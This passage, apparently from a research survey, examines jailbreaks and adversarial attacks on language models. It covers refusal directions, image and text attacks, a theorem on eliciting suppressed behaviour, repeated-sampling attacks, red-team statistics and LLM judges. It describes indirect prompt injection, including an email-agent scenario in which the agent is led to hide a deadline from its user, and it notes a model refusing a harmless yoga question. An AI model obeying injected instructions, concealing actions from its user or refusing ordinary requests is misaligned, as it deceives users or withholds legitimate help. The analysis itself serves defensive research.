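A classifier answers in one step, so it has no opening words for an attacker to exploit. Generative models' weakness at the start of an answer seems to come more from how they are trained than from how they generate text, so it may not show that the problem is new. Qi and colleagues also trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made it more robust to common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses unsafe text well beyond the opening. At positions 20 to 100 of an answer, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for a standard method.

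Models also seem to have the information needed to stop partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn into the middle of answers and examined the network's internal state at that point. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart the further the answer had gone.

### A boundary inside the model

The network may contain something like a decision boundary between prompts. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. A network represents each token as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers compared the average positions for harmful and harmless instructions, and in every model they found one direction that largely controlled refusal.

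When the researchers erased a model's position along that direction, it stopped refusing most harmful requests, and when they pushed the position the other way, it refused harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction works much like the horizontal position h in the toy example, where every point on one side of zero counted as red. The researchers also found that optimized text attacks interfere with this direction, which makes such a jailbreak look like pushing a point across the line at zero in that example.

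Later findings are more complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes 11 kinds of refusal, such as those based on safety or an unclear request, and finds a different direction for each. Pushing along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can control refusal. It also reports that Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, and may still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal.

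In the original experiments, Llama 2 7B with the refusal direction erased gave harmful answers to 79.9 percent of test requests without its default system prompt, but to only 22.6 percent with that prompt, which includes safety guidelines. This suggests that something besides the refusal direction was also affecting its answers.

These findings mostly support the view that the problem is an old one, since a chat model contains something like a classifier for requests, and attacks can succeed by moving a request across its decision boundary. The work by Zhao and colleagues adds a difference that should interest defenders. When an image classifier is fooled, its answer usually no longer reflects what the picture shows, but a jailbroken model may still contain a usable signal that something is wrong.

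### Whether discrete text is the main obstacle

Text is discrete, which limits what an attacker can learn from a gradient. The gradient of the loss shows which small change to a token's internal representation would help the attack, but the nearest real token may be too far away for that estimate to hold. The attacker therefore has to run the model on actual replacements. With 20 tokens to choose and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are a million ways to change a single token and about 10^94 possible sequences.

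Carlini and colleagues tested whether two existing attack programs could make a model emit certain toxic words, a narrow goal that a program can check. Each attack could alter up to 30 tokens. The better one succeeded up to 84 percent of the time against GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, but at most 8 percent of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned to avoid such output.

The attack programs' failure against Vicuna was poor evidence that Vicuna was safe, because the programs also failed on most problems known to have solutions. Carlini and colleagues built these problems with a brute-force search for prompts that made GPT-2 produce a rare next token, one with a probability of about one in a million. They then tested whether the attack programs could find any prompt that did the same. The better program solved 11.1 percent of the problems, and 30.6 percent when it had ten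 times as many tokens to work with.

They then attacked models that accept images. In these models, an encoder turns a picture into the same kind of numbers that represent words, and the language model processes them along with the text. The path from pixel to output is continuous, so the standard gradient attack on image classifiers applies without modification. It succeeded every time on all four versions of open models they tried, and needed only small changes to the starting image. It worked even on Mini GPT-4, which uses Vicuna with its weights unchanged as the language model, although text attacks on Vicuna had almost always failed.

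This is good evidence that discrete text made a weakness harder to find without removing it. The test is imperfect, because a picture gives the attacker far more numbers to adjust than 30 tokens do, and because the encoder can produce representations that match no word, which safety training on text would not have covered. The models were also small, and the measure of harm was a list of forbidden words.

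Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better programs would find text attacks too. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues published a program that found them. It optimized prompts on open models, and those prompts also worked on commercial chatbots. But Rando and colleagues still describe searches over text as "extremely inefficient and close to random search".

### Which attacks carry over to other models

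Attackers usually don't have the weights of a commercial model, so they have to prepare an attack on another model. This can limit the usefulness of image attacks, even though images are much easier to optimize than text. Two groups found in 2024 that image attacks on generative models did not transfer from one model to another, although altered pictures transfer between image classifiers and text jailbreaks transfer between language models.

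*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation. Two networks trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for the same inputs, but they may arrange their internal representations quite differently. In this explanation, an attack on the input exploits what the networks have in common, while an attack on the representation exploits an arrangement specific to one network.

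The paper's simplest case uses a network that computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a representation with H numbers and w is a list of weights. A second network computes the same function, but its representation is rotated at random. Any change to x therefore affects both networks equally. An attacker then adds the same vector to both representations, chosen to do the most damage to the first network for its length. The damage to the second network, as a fraction of the damage to the first, averages zero, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)), or 1.2 percent when H is 4,096. Half the time, the vector helps the second network.

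Gupta and colleagues then tested real networks, starting with ten image classifiers that they trained to differ only in their random starting point. Attacks on the pixels carried over between them, but attacks on internal layers mostly didn't. With language models, they optimized 80 word representations that correspond to no real words. These worked on the model they were optimized on but almost never on others. For models that accept images, they optimized ordinary text against two models at a time and tried it on 14 others. The success rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the target model.

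On this account, an image acts on such a model more like interference with its internal state than like data. That would explain why image attacks work so well on a known model but so badly on an unknown one. But they did transfer between models with closely matching representations, and *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) claims that better-designed image attacks transfer more widely.

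Attacks on a model's inner layers fail to transfer to other models, whether the model is a classifier or a language model. This is what we would expect if attacks on generative models are an old problem in a new form. It also means that the discreteness of text protects developers less than it seems to, because the attacks that are hardest to find are also the most likely to work on a model the attacker can't see.

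Attacking other generative models requires only a different loss. An autoencoder compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. An attacker can look for a small change to a picture that makes the rebuilt version resemble some other picture, by minimizing the distance between the two. Someone attacking an image generator through its text prompt must again search over discrete inputs, usually to get a picture the developer has tried to suppress. If the generator also accepts a picture to edit, the attacker can alter that continuous input, as in the experiments by Carlini and colleagues.

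Repeating the experiment with known solutions would show whether programs are catching up with people, as those who see this as an old problem expect. Brute force was practical only on GPT-2, but the same test could be run on much larger models by training them to output a key when given a secret input, as Schwinn and colleagues propose. If today's programs find most of the inputs known to exist, the difficulty was in the engineering. If they still find only one in ten, Rando and colleagues are right that the search has become fundamentally harder.

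### A theorem about suppressed behavior

Searching for a prompt that produces a given behavior can succeed only if such a prompt exists. Microsoft's red team assumes that a long enough prompt exists even for rare behavior. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves this, but only under certain conditions.

They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture, like the two heaps of points:

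P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved part of the model, P₊ is a well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model has read anything. Every sentence has a score for some behavior, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. The average score of P₋ is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. The number β measures how easy the two parts are to tell apart. When sentences are drawn from P₋, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and the logarithm of the ratio averages more than β.

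Under these assumptions there is a prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. So the whole model behaves almost as badly as its worst part.

The reason is Bayes' rule. After the model has read a prompt s, the odds that it is continuing as P₋ and not as P₊ are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies these odds by about e^β. The first logarithm in the formula is the part needed to overcome the small starting weight, and the other two add a margin so that the remaining good behavior changes the average by less than ε.

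If log 1/α = 20, which makes α about two in a billion, and β = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives (20 + 4.6 + 1.4)/10, or about 2.6 sentences. Each sentence multiplies the odds of bad behavior by about 22,000, so the odds are about 1 to 22,000 after one sentence, 1 to 1 after two, and 22,000 to 1 after three.

If the developer trains the model further and makes the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer, the sum in parentheses grows by log 1,000, or 6.9, so the attacker's prompt needs only about 0.7 of a sentence more. A thousandfold drop in the error rate would be a large improvement for a classifier, but here it barely hinders the attacker.

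Extensions of the theorem cover settings where the attacker needs more text. If the developer puts fixed instructions in front of every conversation, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the attacker needs more text than in a single prompt because the model's own refusals count as evidence for P₊. If the developer generates n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (log n)/β more sentences, which is again 0.7 for a thousand answers.

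Three pushes of 10 add up to 30, much as a thousand pushes of 0.001 added up to 1 in the linear classifier. A simple spam filter that adds up the evidence from each word has the same weakness, since a spammer can pad an advertisement with innocent words until the total changes sign. The theorem's core is an old attack on a sum, although the theorem is often taken as a sign of something peculiar to generative models. The newer part is that the sum determines how the model will continue, and so what the attacker can get out of it.

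### Whether the assumptions hold

Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not separate a real model into P₋ and P₊, so they used stand-ins. For P₋ they fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable, and for P₊ they used the unmodified chat model. They estimated β at about 20. They also sampled sentences from the disagreeable copy and gave them to the chat model as a prompt. Over roughly three sentences, the chat model's distribution approached the copy's and its answers got worse. Meta's default instructions delayed this change by about one sentence.

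Wolf and colleagues consider it plausible that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20 for the Llama family and the behaviors they tried. With ε at 0.01, the required length is then 1.2 to 7.2 sentences.

These numbers are rough because they come from stand-ins. Wolf and colleagues used the chat model as P₊ when they estimated β, but as the whole mixture when they observed it converge to P₋. In the theory, P₊ stays distinct from P₋ however long the prompt gets, while the mixture converges to P₋, so one model can't be a good substitute for both. They acknowledge that the fine-tuned copy isn't a true part of the model and that their estimates are approximate.

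The paper also reports a puzzling result: β was about five times smaller for the version of the model without safety training. One possible explanation, which the paper leaves as a conjecture, is that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also more distinct, and therefore easier to elicit. With invented numbers, if training raised log 1/α from 10 to 20 and β from 2 to 10, the prompt needed would shrink from 8 sentences to 2.6.

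Calling the model a mixture assumes little, because any distribution can be divided into a better and a worse part. The more demanding assumptions are that P₋ stays bad after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes. A model that had learned to break off and refuse after several sentences of harmful text might have no such part. Deeper forms of safety training are meant to produce this behavior, so the theorem probably describes shallow training better than deep training. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, a limitation that matters more for detailed instructions than for rudeness. However badly P₋ behaves, it may lack the information needed to make a weapon.

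*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) independently supports the Bayesian part of the argument. The researchers trained small models, suppressed one of their abilities by further training, and then put examples of the suppressed behavior in the prompt. With enough examples the behavior returned, and a formula based on Bayes' rule accurately predicted when. They found similar results with larger, publicly available chat models. The further training had lowered the behavior's starting probability without removing the behavior, as Wolf and colleagues assume.

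A direct test would use a series of models with increasing amounts of safety training. If the mixture account is right, the required prompt length should rise slowly, in proportion to log 1/α. If deep training makes it rise sharply, or if no prompt is long enough, the theorem is correct but doesn't apply to those models. It also doesn't apply to a product that blocks bad answers with a separate filter.

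### Data that act as instructions

The attacker in Wolf and colleagues' theorem writes the prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes only outside material that the model reads, but the same formula, p(output | everything read so far), covers both cases. Developers mark where the user's request and outside material begin and end, and train models to treat them differently, but the model learns only a tendency to do so, and training doesn't guarantee that it always will.

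A spam filter also reads text written by attackers. If an email contains the sentence "mark this message as safe", those words may change the email's score a little, as any words would. But the filter can still only label the email as spam or not spam. An assistant that reads the same email may be able to forward messages, delete files or pay an invoice.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controls a marketing message in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a critical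 contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final reply concealed it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, which is about 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of the quarter they submitted for judging.

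Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable these models are within a single turn. Participants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would have to guess much of this. But participants couldn't build up an attack over several turns, and an attacker who can easily retry needs to succeed only once. Several of the paper's coauthors work for companies whose models were in the competition.

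The gap between the best and worst model is seventeenfold, although the scenarios and tools were the same and similar numbers of people attacked most models. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the view that the surrounding system matters more than the model. More capable models were only slightly more robust, so capability explained little of the gap. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several developers, much as a picture altered to fool one classifier can also fool another. Successes rose steadily with attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find.

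The models in that competition date from 2025. Gray Swan held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. The report also describes a three-week contest with cash prizes for attacks on agents in software that companies ship. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, gives higher success rates for a mix of old and recent models. The attacks succeeded 19.6 percent of the time as judged by a language model, and 15.4 percent as measured by a fixed set of checks. They also disrupted ordinary work, reducing the share of tasks completed by GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, from 77.5 to 62.6 percent by the language model's judgment. The success rates in *INFUSE* aren't comparable with the competition's, because the attacks, tasks and models differ.

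Prompt injection partly supports each of the three views. The attacker's instructions arrive through a document or a web page, as people who test whole products would expect. The harm depends on which tools the agent may use and whether anyone has to approve its actions. But the attack also requires a model that can take on a new task just from reading a description of it.

Two experiments would help separate these explanations. In the first, researchers would change the agent's permissions and the model one at a time and compare how much each change reduces the harm. In the second, they would train a model from the start to receive instructions and data through separate inputs. If injections still worked on this model, the weakness would lie in how generative models use whatever they read, but if injections mostly stopped working, it would lie in the input format, which developers could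 change.

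## Testing a model that gives different answers each time

Because a language model samples its answers, one safe answer is only weak evidence that the rest will be safe, even when the attack is simple. The most robust model in Gray Swan's prompt injection competition failed in 0.5 percent of attempts. A tester who made only one attempt would almost certainly see the model behave well. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker who made 139 would have a better than even chance of at least one success.

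### From one answer to a thousand

Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful answer with probability p. One answer is safe with probability 1 − p. If each answer comes from a fresh conversation, the answers are independent, and all k of them are safe with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

The suppressed red points in the toy example appear at a rate of p = 0.001. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 percent after 100 answers, 63 percent after 1,000, and above 99.99 percent after 10,000.

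In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their three judging methods found a harmful answer. They then collected 100 answers to each request, using the same wording and a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software. A language model acting as judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and in an informal check by hand the figure was about 42 percent. Even a request that gets a harmful answer only 0.7 percent of the time has about a 50 percent chance of getting at least one in 100 answers.

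Testing at temperature zero removes most of the variation but hides the risk that sampling would produce a harmful answer. A prompt that the model would start to refuse 51 percent of the time looks the same as one it would start to refuse 99.9 percent of the time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes an illustrative jailbreak prompt whose temperature-zero answer passed automatic filters and human inspection, although sampling revealed a substantial share of harmful answers.

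For a classifier with fixed weights, the probability that a given input causes a failure is either 0 or 1, so one trial is enough to tell which. The uncertainty in testing a classifier is about inputs that nobody has tried yet.

Classifiers can be random too. Some defenses for image classifiers randomly transform each picture before classifying it. Schwinn and colleagues mention that testers learned to attack these defenses by averaging the gradient over the random transformations. Other systems classify many noisy copies of a picture and take a vote, which allows a probabilistic guarantee. If a classifier has ten labels, a tester can estimate roughly how often each one comes up from a few hundred runs, but a language model can write too many different texts for any feasible number of runs to do this for each of them.

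### How many clean trials a bound requires

A tester who has seen n answers and no failures wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual approach rules out any rate that would have produced a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate left satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, this gives an upper bound of p ≈ 3/n at 95 percent confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

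At 95 percent confidence, one trial without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. A hundred trials without a failure lower that bound to 3 percent, and a thousand lower it to 0.3 percent. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million answers requires about three million trials without a failure, which would take nearly a year if run one after another at ten seconds each. With one failure in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

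The bound also applies only to the mix of prompts in the test. Three million clean answers to ordinary questions don't limit how often the model fails when an attacker picks the questions, let alone when a program has optimized the prompt.

### Prompts with different failure rates

Very different sets of prompts can have the same average failure rate. If a thousand prompts have an average rate of 0.1 percent, each might fail 0.1 percent of the time, or one might always fail and the others never. A test with one answer per prompt would find one failure on average in both cases. But an attacker who tries each prompt a thousand times can expect a harmful answer from about 632 prompts in the first case and from one in the second. Calculations that use only the average rate therefore tend to overstate how many prompts will eventually fail.

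Real prompts lie between these extremes, and the spread of their failure rates determines how quickly an attacker breaks more of them. After k attempts on each prompt, the attacker has broken most prompts with failure rates well above 1/k but few with rates well below it, so the share still unbroken is roughly the share with rates below 1/k. Suppose that for small p, the share of prompts with a rate below p is proportional to p^0.3. The unbroken share is then roughly proportional to k^(−0.3), so every tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves it.

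This is a power law, and it declines far more slowly than the formula for a single prompt. If every prompt had a rate of 0.001, the unbroken share would fall from 37 percent after 1,000 attempts to about 0.005 percent after 10,000. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) treats it as well established that averaging over unequal rates produces exact or approximate power laws.

Temperature also changes how harmful answers are spread across prompts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested 100 harmful prompts on Llama 2 under 49 combinations of sampling settings, with 49 answers for each. On average, about 20 percent of answers were harmful, except at the highest temperatures. As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to draw a harmful answer, while for others the chance went from practically zero to slightly above it. As a result, more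 prompts drew at least one harmful answer in 49, even where the average hardly changed.

### Ten thousand attempts per request

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) turned repeated sampling into an attack. They took 159 harmful requests from a public benchmark and made small random changes to the form of each, leaving it readable. For each request, they sampled one answer per altered version until a language model flagged an answer as harmful or they had made 10,000 attempts. They then reviewed every flagged answer by hand and counted it as a success if it gave information relevant to the request, even if incomplete.

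Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6 percent of the requests when asked once in plain wording. The attack succeeded on 41 percent of the requests within 100 attempts and on 78 percent within 10,000. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 89 percent within 10,000 attempts. A run with 100 attempts per request cost $9 on GPT-4o and succeeded on half of the requests. These models are from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the way success grows with attempts is still informative.

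On the strongest model from each of three companies, 500 altered versions of a request succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as 500 identical copies, so repetition alone did not account for the result. Plain repetition can be more effective in other settings. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 unaltered requests, at the very high temperature of 2.0, and had at least one success on 83 percent of the requests. An earlier study reported 88 percent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model and less than 60 percent for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

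The attack also worked at temperature zero. Success rates fell by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Random changes to the input can therefore replace much of the randomness in the output. This makes a sampled model look more like a classifier. An attacker gains nothing by sending a classifier the same picture twice, but may gain a lot by sending thousands of different ones, as in the test set attack Gilmer and colleagues described.

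Most of the successful prompts were unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues tried them again at temperature 1, they worked between 15 and 46 percent of the time, depending on the model. A developer who tries a reported jailbreak once and gets a refusal therefore has little evidence that it doesn't work. If the prompt works 15 percent of the time, the developer needs 19 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it work at least once.

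The researchers fitted the success rate after N attempts with the formula

−log(success rate) = aN^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each model. When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the unbroken share, so this is nearly the power law that unequal failure rates would produce. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the success rate on text requests after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were too low for models that ended with high success rates.

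*Escaping Alignment* disputes that the curve is a clean power law. The decline appears to switch to a faster, exponential one, which the paper attributes to the limited size of the datasets. This is plausible because a finite set of requests has a hardest one. Once the number of attempts is much larger than the inverse of the model's failure rate on that request, the share of requests still unbroken has to fall exponentially.

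### Forecasting failures nobody has seen yet

A developer faces a related problem before release. Testers may try a thousand queries, while users will send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Anthropic, tried to predict failures at the larger scale from a small test. If query i has failure probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is

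1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When all the probabilities are equal, this is the earlier formula. When they differ, a few bad queries may contribute most of the risk.

To measure very small probabilities, the researchers mostly chose a specific harmful text and calculated its probability directly, in one pass through the network, instead of sampling until the model failed. This can measure the probability of an answer that would appear once in a billion samples. But the method understates the risk because the model could express the same information in other words, so they also used other measures, including the share of sampled answers that contained a revealing keyword.

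They then looked at how the worst query's failure probability, p, rises with the number of queries. Their method assumes that −log p shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10^(−6) and the worst of 1,000 has 10^(−4). In base 10, −log p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more steps shrink it to about 2.7 and then 1.8, so the worst of 100,000 queries should fail about 1.7 percent of the time. In practice, they fitted a line to the ten highest-risk queries in the test.

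They tested this with 100,000 machine-written queries about each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used only 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72 percent of forecasts of the worst query were that close, and 34 percent were too low. A simpler method based on the average query gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

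The forecasts' average error was still 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries rank highest. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who learns from each refusal will violate that assumption.

### Measuring the whole distribution

Several papers from 2026 try to estimate the probability of rare failures more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a method for doing this with harmful outputs. The research had a grant for testing "safe" models with "unsafe alter egos", which suggests that it uses a standard technique called importance sampling. In this technique, a tester draws answers from an altered copy of the model that fails often, then weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided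 by its probability under the copy.

Suppose the original fails once in a million answers and the copy fails half the time. If the ratio between the two models' probabilities were the same for every failure, 100 answers from the copy would be enough to estimate the original's failure rate to within about 20 percent. In practice the ratio varies widely, and the estimate can miss any kind of failure that the copy rarely produces. The tester also needs both models' token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get.

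Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), measures how far a model's distribution over next tokens moves when the input changes slightly. For systems that return a decision, it instead measures the probability that the decision stays the same. The first measure corresponds to generative models and the second to classifiers, but a distance between distributions is poor at detecting rare harm. Suppose the probability of a harmful token rises from zero to one in a thousand, and the probability of a harmless token falls by the same amount. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, the main distance the thesis proposes, then reaches only 0.05 percent of its maximum. A harmless change of wording could produce a much larger divergence.

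### Deciding what counts as a failure

All these calculations assume that the tester can recognize a failure. Testers with thousands of answers to check usually use another language model to judge whether each answer is a failure.

The choice of judge can reverse how an attack ranks. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three small open models. One attack, which translated requests into languages with little training data, ranked first with a success rate of 96.0 percent when a program searched the answers for refusal phrases, but last with 2.7 percent when a language model judged them. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers only translated the request back into English. In the experiment with 100 answers to each unaltered request, the phrase search gave a success rate of 100 percent, twice the language-model judge's rate.

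Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k answers is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If f is 1 percent and each request gets 50 answers, about 39 percent of requests would count as broken even if the model never gave a harmful answer. With 10,000 answers per request, nearly all would, which is why Hughes and colleagues checked flagged answers by hand. False alarms can also make an attack look weaker. Their process usually stopped at a flagged answer. If a person later rejected the flag, the request could count as unbroken even though more attempts might have succeeded.

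Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected success rate for single answers, where α is the true rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags:

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one example, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each system's answers correctly. The reported failure rates are still different, at 60 percent for the first system and 46 percent for the second. These figures follow if the judge flags 90 percent of harmful answers and 30 percent of harmless ones from the first system, but 76 and 16 percent from the second.

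The same formula shows that rare failures are hard to measure. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, TPR is 90 percent and FPR is 1 percent, the reported rate is about 1.1 percent, which is eleven times too high. In a test of three million answers, a judge this good would raise about 30,000 false alarms for people to check.

Judges may do much worse than this on the answers that matter. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers that four open models gave to direct requests and several kinds of attack. On average, the judges were only slightly better than chance. The labels cover only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the plain refusals that most judges get right. The result therefore doesn't mean that the judges are useless in general.

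By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of those flagged answers harmful, or about 22 percent. The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. The researchers suggest multiplying a reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. At 22 percent, a reported rate of 50 percent becomes 11 percent. The share that is really harmful varies with the attack, the model and the subject, so no single correction fits every test. The labelers looked for compliance, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful.

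A judge can also favor particular defenses. Rando and colleagues note that a defense with a filter similar to the judge may get a nearly perfect score, because the filter removes the answers the judge would flag. Attackers can also target judges. Maloyan inserted text into the material a small open judge model was assessing and got the verdict he wanted in up to 73.8 percent of attempts. A committee of seven different models reduced this to 19.3 percent.

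Sometimes the error comes from the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that a published test treated as forbidden, and found only one whose answer would clearly break the developer's policy.

### What a red-team report should state

A report should state how many attempts were made per request and whether the success rate is a percentage of answers or of requests. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues reexamined, a method that varied the sampling settings succeeded on 89 percent of requests, while a rival method that optimized prompts succeeded on 31 percent. But the first method was allowed 392 answers per request and the second only one. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98 percent. A fair baseline gives the unaltered request as many attempts as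 the attack.

The report should also give the temperature and other settings, and every version of the attack that the testers tried. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested nine versions of one attack on a small open model. The best version succeeded on 69 percent of requests and the average version on 40 percent, while at least one version succeeded on 88 percent. They recommend publishing all three figures. The 88 percent figure needs a further check, because testing nine versions means making nine attempts at each request, and part of the gain may come from repetition.

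Readers also need the model's exact version, the test date, and the judge's version, instructions and threshold. To estimate the judge's error rates, people should check answers this model gave under this attack, including some the judge marked as safe.

The confidence interval should be based on the number of requests. Nguyen and colleagues collected 5,000 answers to 50 unaltered requests. If those 50 were a random sample of harmful requests, a success rate of 50 percent would have a 95 percent interval of roughly 36 to 64 percent, however many answers each request received. A researcher could usefully report that 12 of 200 requests produced at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts each at temperature 1, that two people confirmed the answers were harmful, and that the 95 percent interval was about 3 to 10 percent.

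The three views differ little on these statistics. The repeated-sampling formula supports the view that the problem is old, since it also covers the test set attack on classifiers. Those who see a new problem have the stronger argument about judging outputs, which has no real counterpart when a classifier mislabels a picture.

People who focus first on the surrounding system would ask how many attempts a real attacker gets. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that providers often suspended the researchers' accounts for sending harmful material to commercial models for judging. If a service closes an account after 20 attempts and each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, an attacker has about a 2 percent chance of succeeding per account and would need about 50 accounts, on average, to succeed once.

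## Recovering training data

Repeated requests can eventually make a generative model reproduce a passage from its training data, just as they can make it produce a harmful answer. Training sets may contain private email, medical notes and copyrighted books, so a leaked passage can do damage even if its content is harmless in itself. Classifiers also leak information about their training data, but the attacker usually infers something about a record and seldom recovers the record itself.

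### What leaks from a classifier

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained a classifier only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they have the disease. The simplest attack uses the classifier's confidence, because a network trained many times on the same records usually gives them higher confidence than similar records outside the training set.

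Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of at least 95 percent to 80 percent of its training records, and to 50 percent of comparable records from outside the training set. If half of the attacker's candidates are members, labeling the records at or above that threshold members and the rest non-members is right 65 percent of the time. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, about 98 percent of the records labeled members are not members. Researchers therefore often ask how many members an attack can identify while mislabeling very few non-members. In 2017, Shokri and colleagues improved the attack by training imitation classifiers on similar data. They knew which records each imitation was trained on, so they could measure how the scores of members and non-members differ.

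In model inversion, the attacker has only a label and tries to learn what its training records look like. Starting from a blank image, a program adjusts the pixels to raise the probability of that label. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues did this to face recognition models and got blurred but recognizable portraits from people's names. Each label stood for one person, so an average of the class resembled that person. For the label "cat", the same search produces cat-like features that match no particular photograph. It reveals even less about a classifier that separates red points from blue points with a line, because the probability of red keeps rising to the right and the search moves past all the data.

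Attackers can also recover whole training records from a classifier, as in the work by Haim and colleagues that NIST's taxonomy cites. But that attack requires the network's parameters, while anyone who can prompt a generative model may be able to extract a record from it.

### Why a generative model can return the record

Developers train a generative model by adjusting its weights to minimize

−Σᵢ log p(xᵢ)

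over the training examples xᵢ. With unlimited capacity and n different examples, the best solution is to give each example a probability of 1/n and everything else zero. Every sample would then be a copy of a training example. Real networks are far too small to store all their training data, and they get a lower loss on most of it by learning patterns that many texts share. But a text that occurs hundreds of times counts hundreds of times in the sum, so training rewards storing it. A classifier's loss depends only on the probability of the label. To get a two-way label right, a network needs at most one bit of information about each record.

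A model has memorized a text if someone can reconstruct it from the weights by any means. Extraction is the narrower case in which the model outputs the text. Extraction therefore proves memorization, but a model may never output a text it has memorized.

The usual test splits 100 tokens of known training text into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The tester gives the model the prefix and checks whether it generates exactly the suffix. The probability that it does is the product of the suffix tokens' probabilities.

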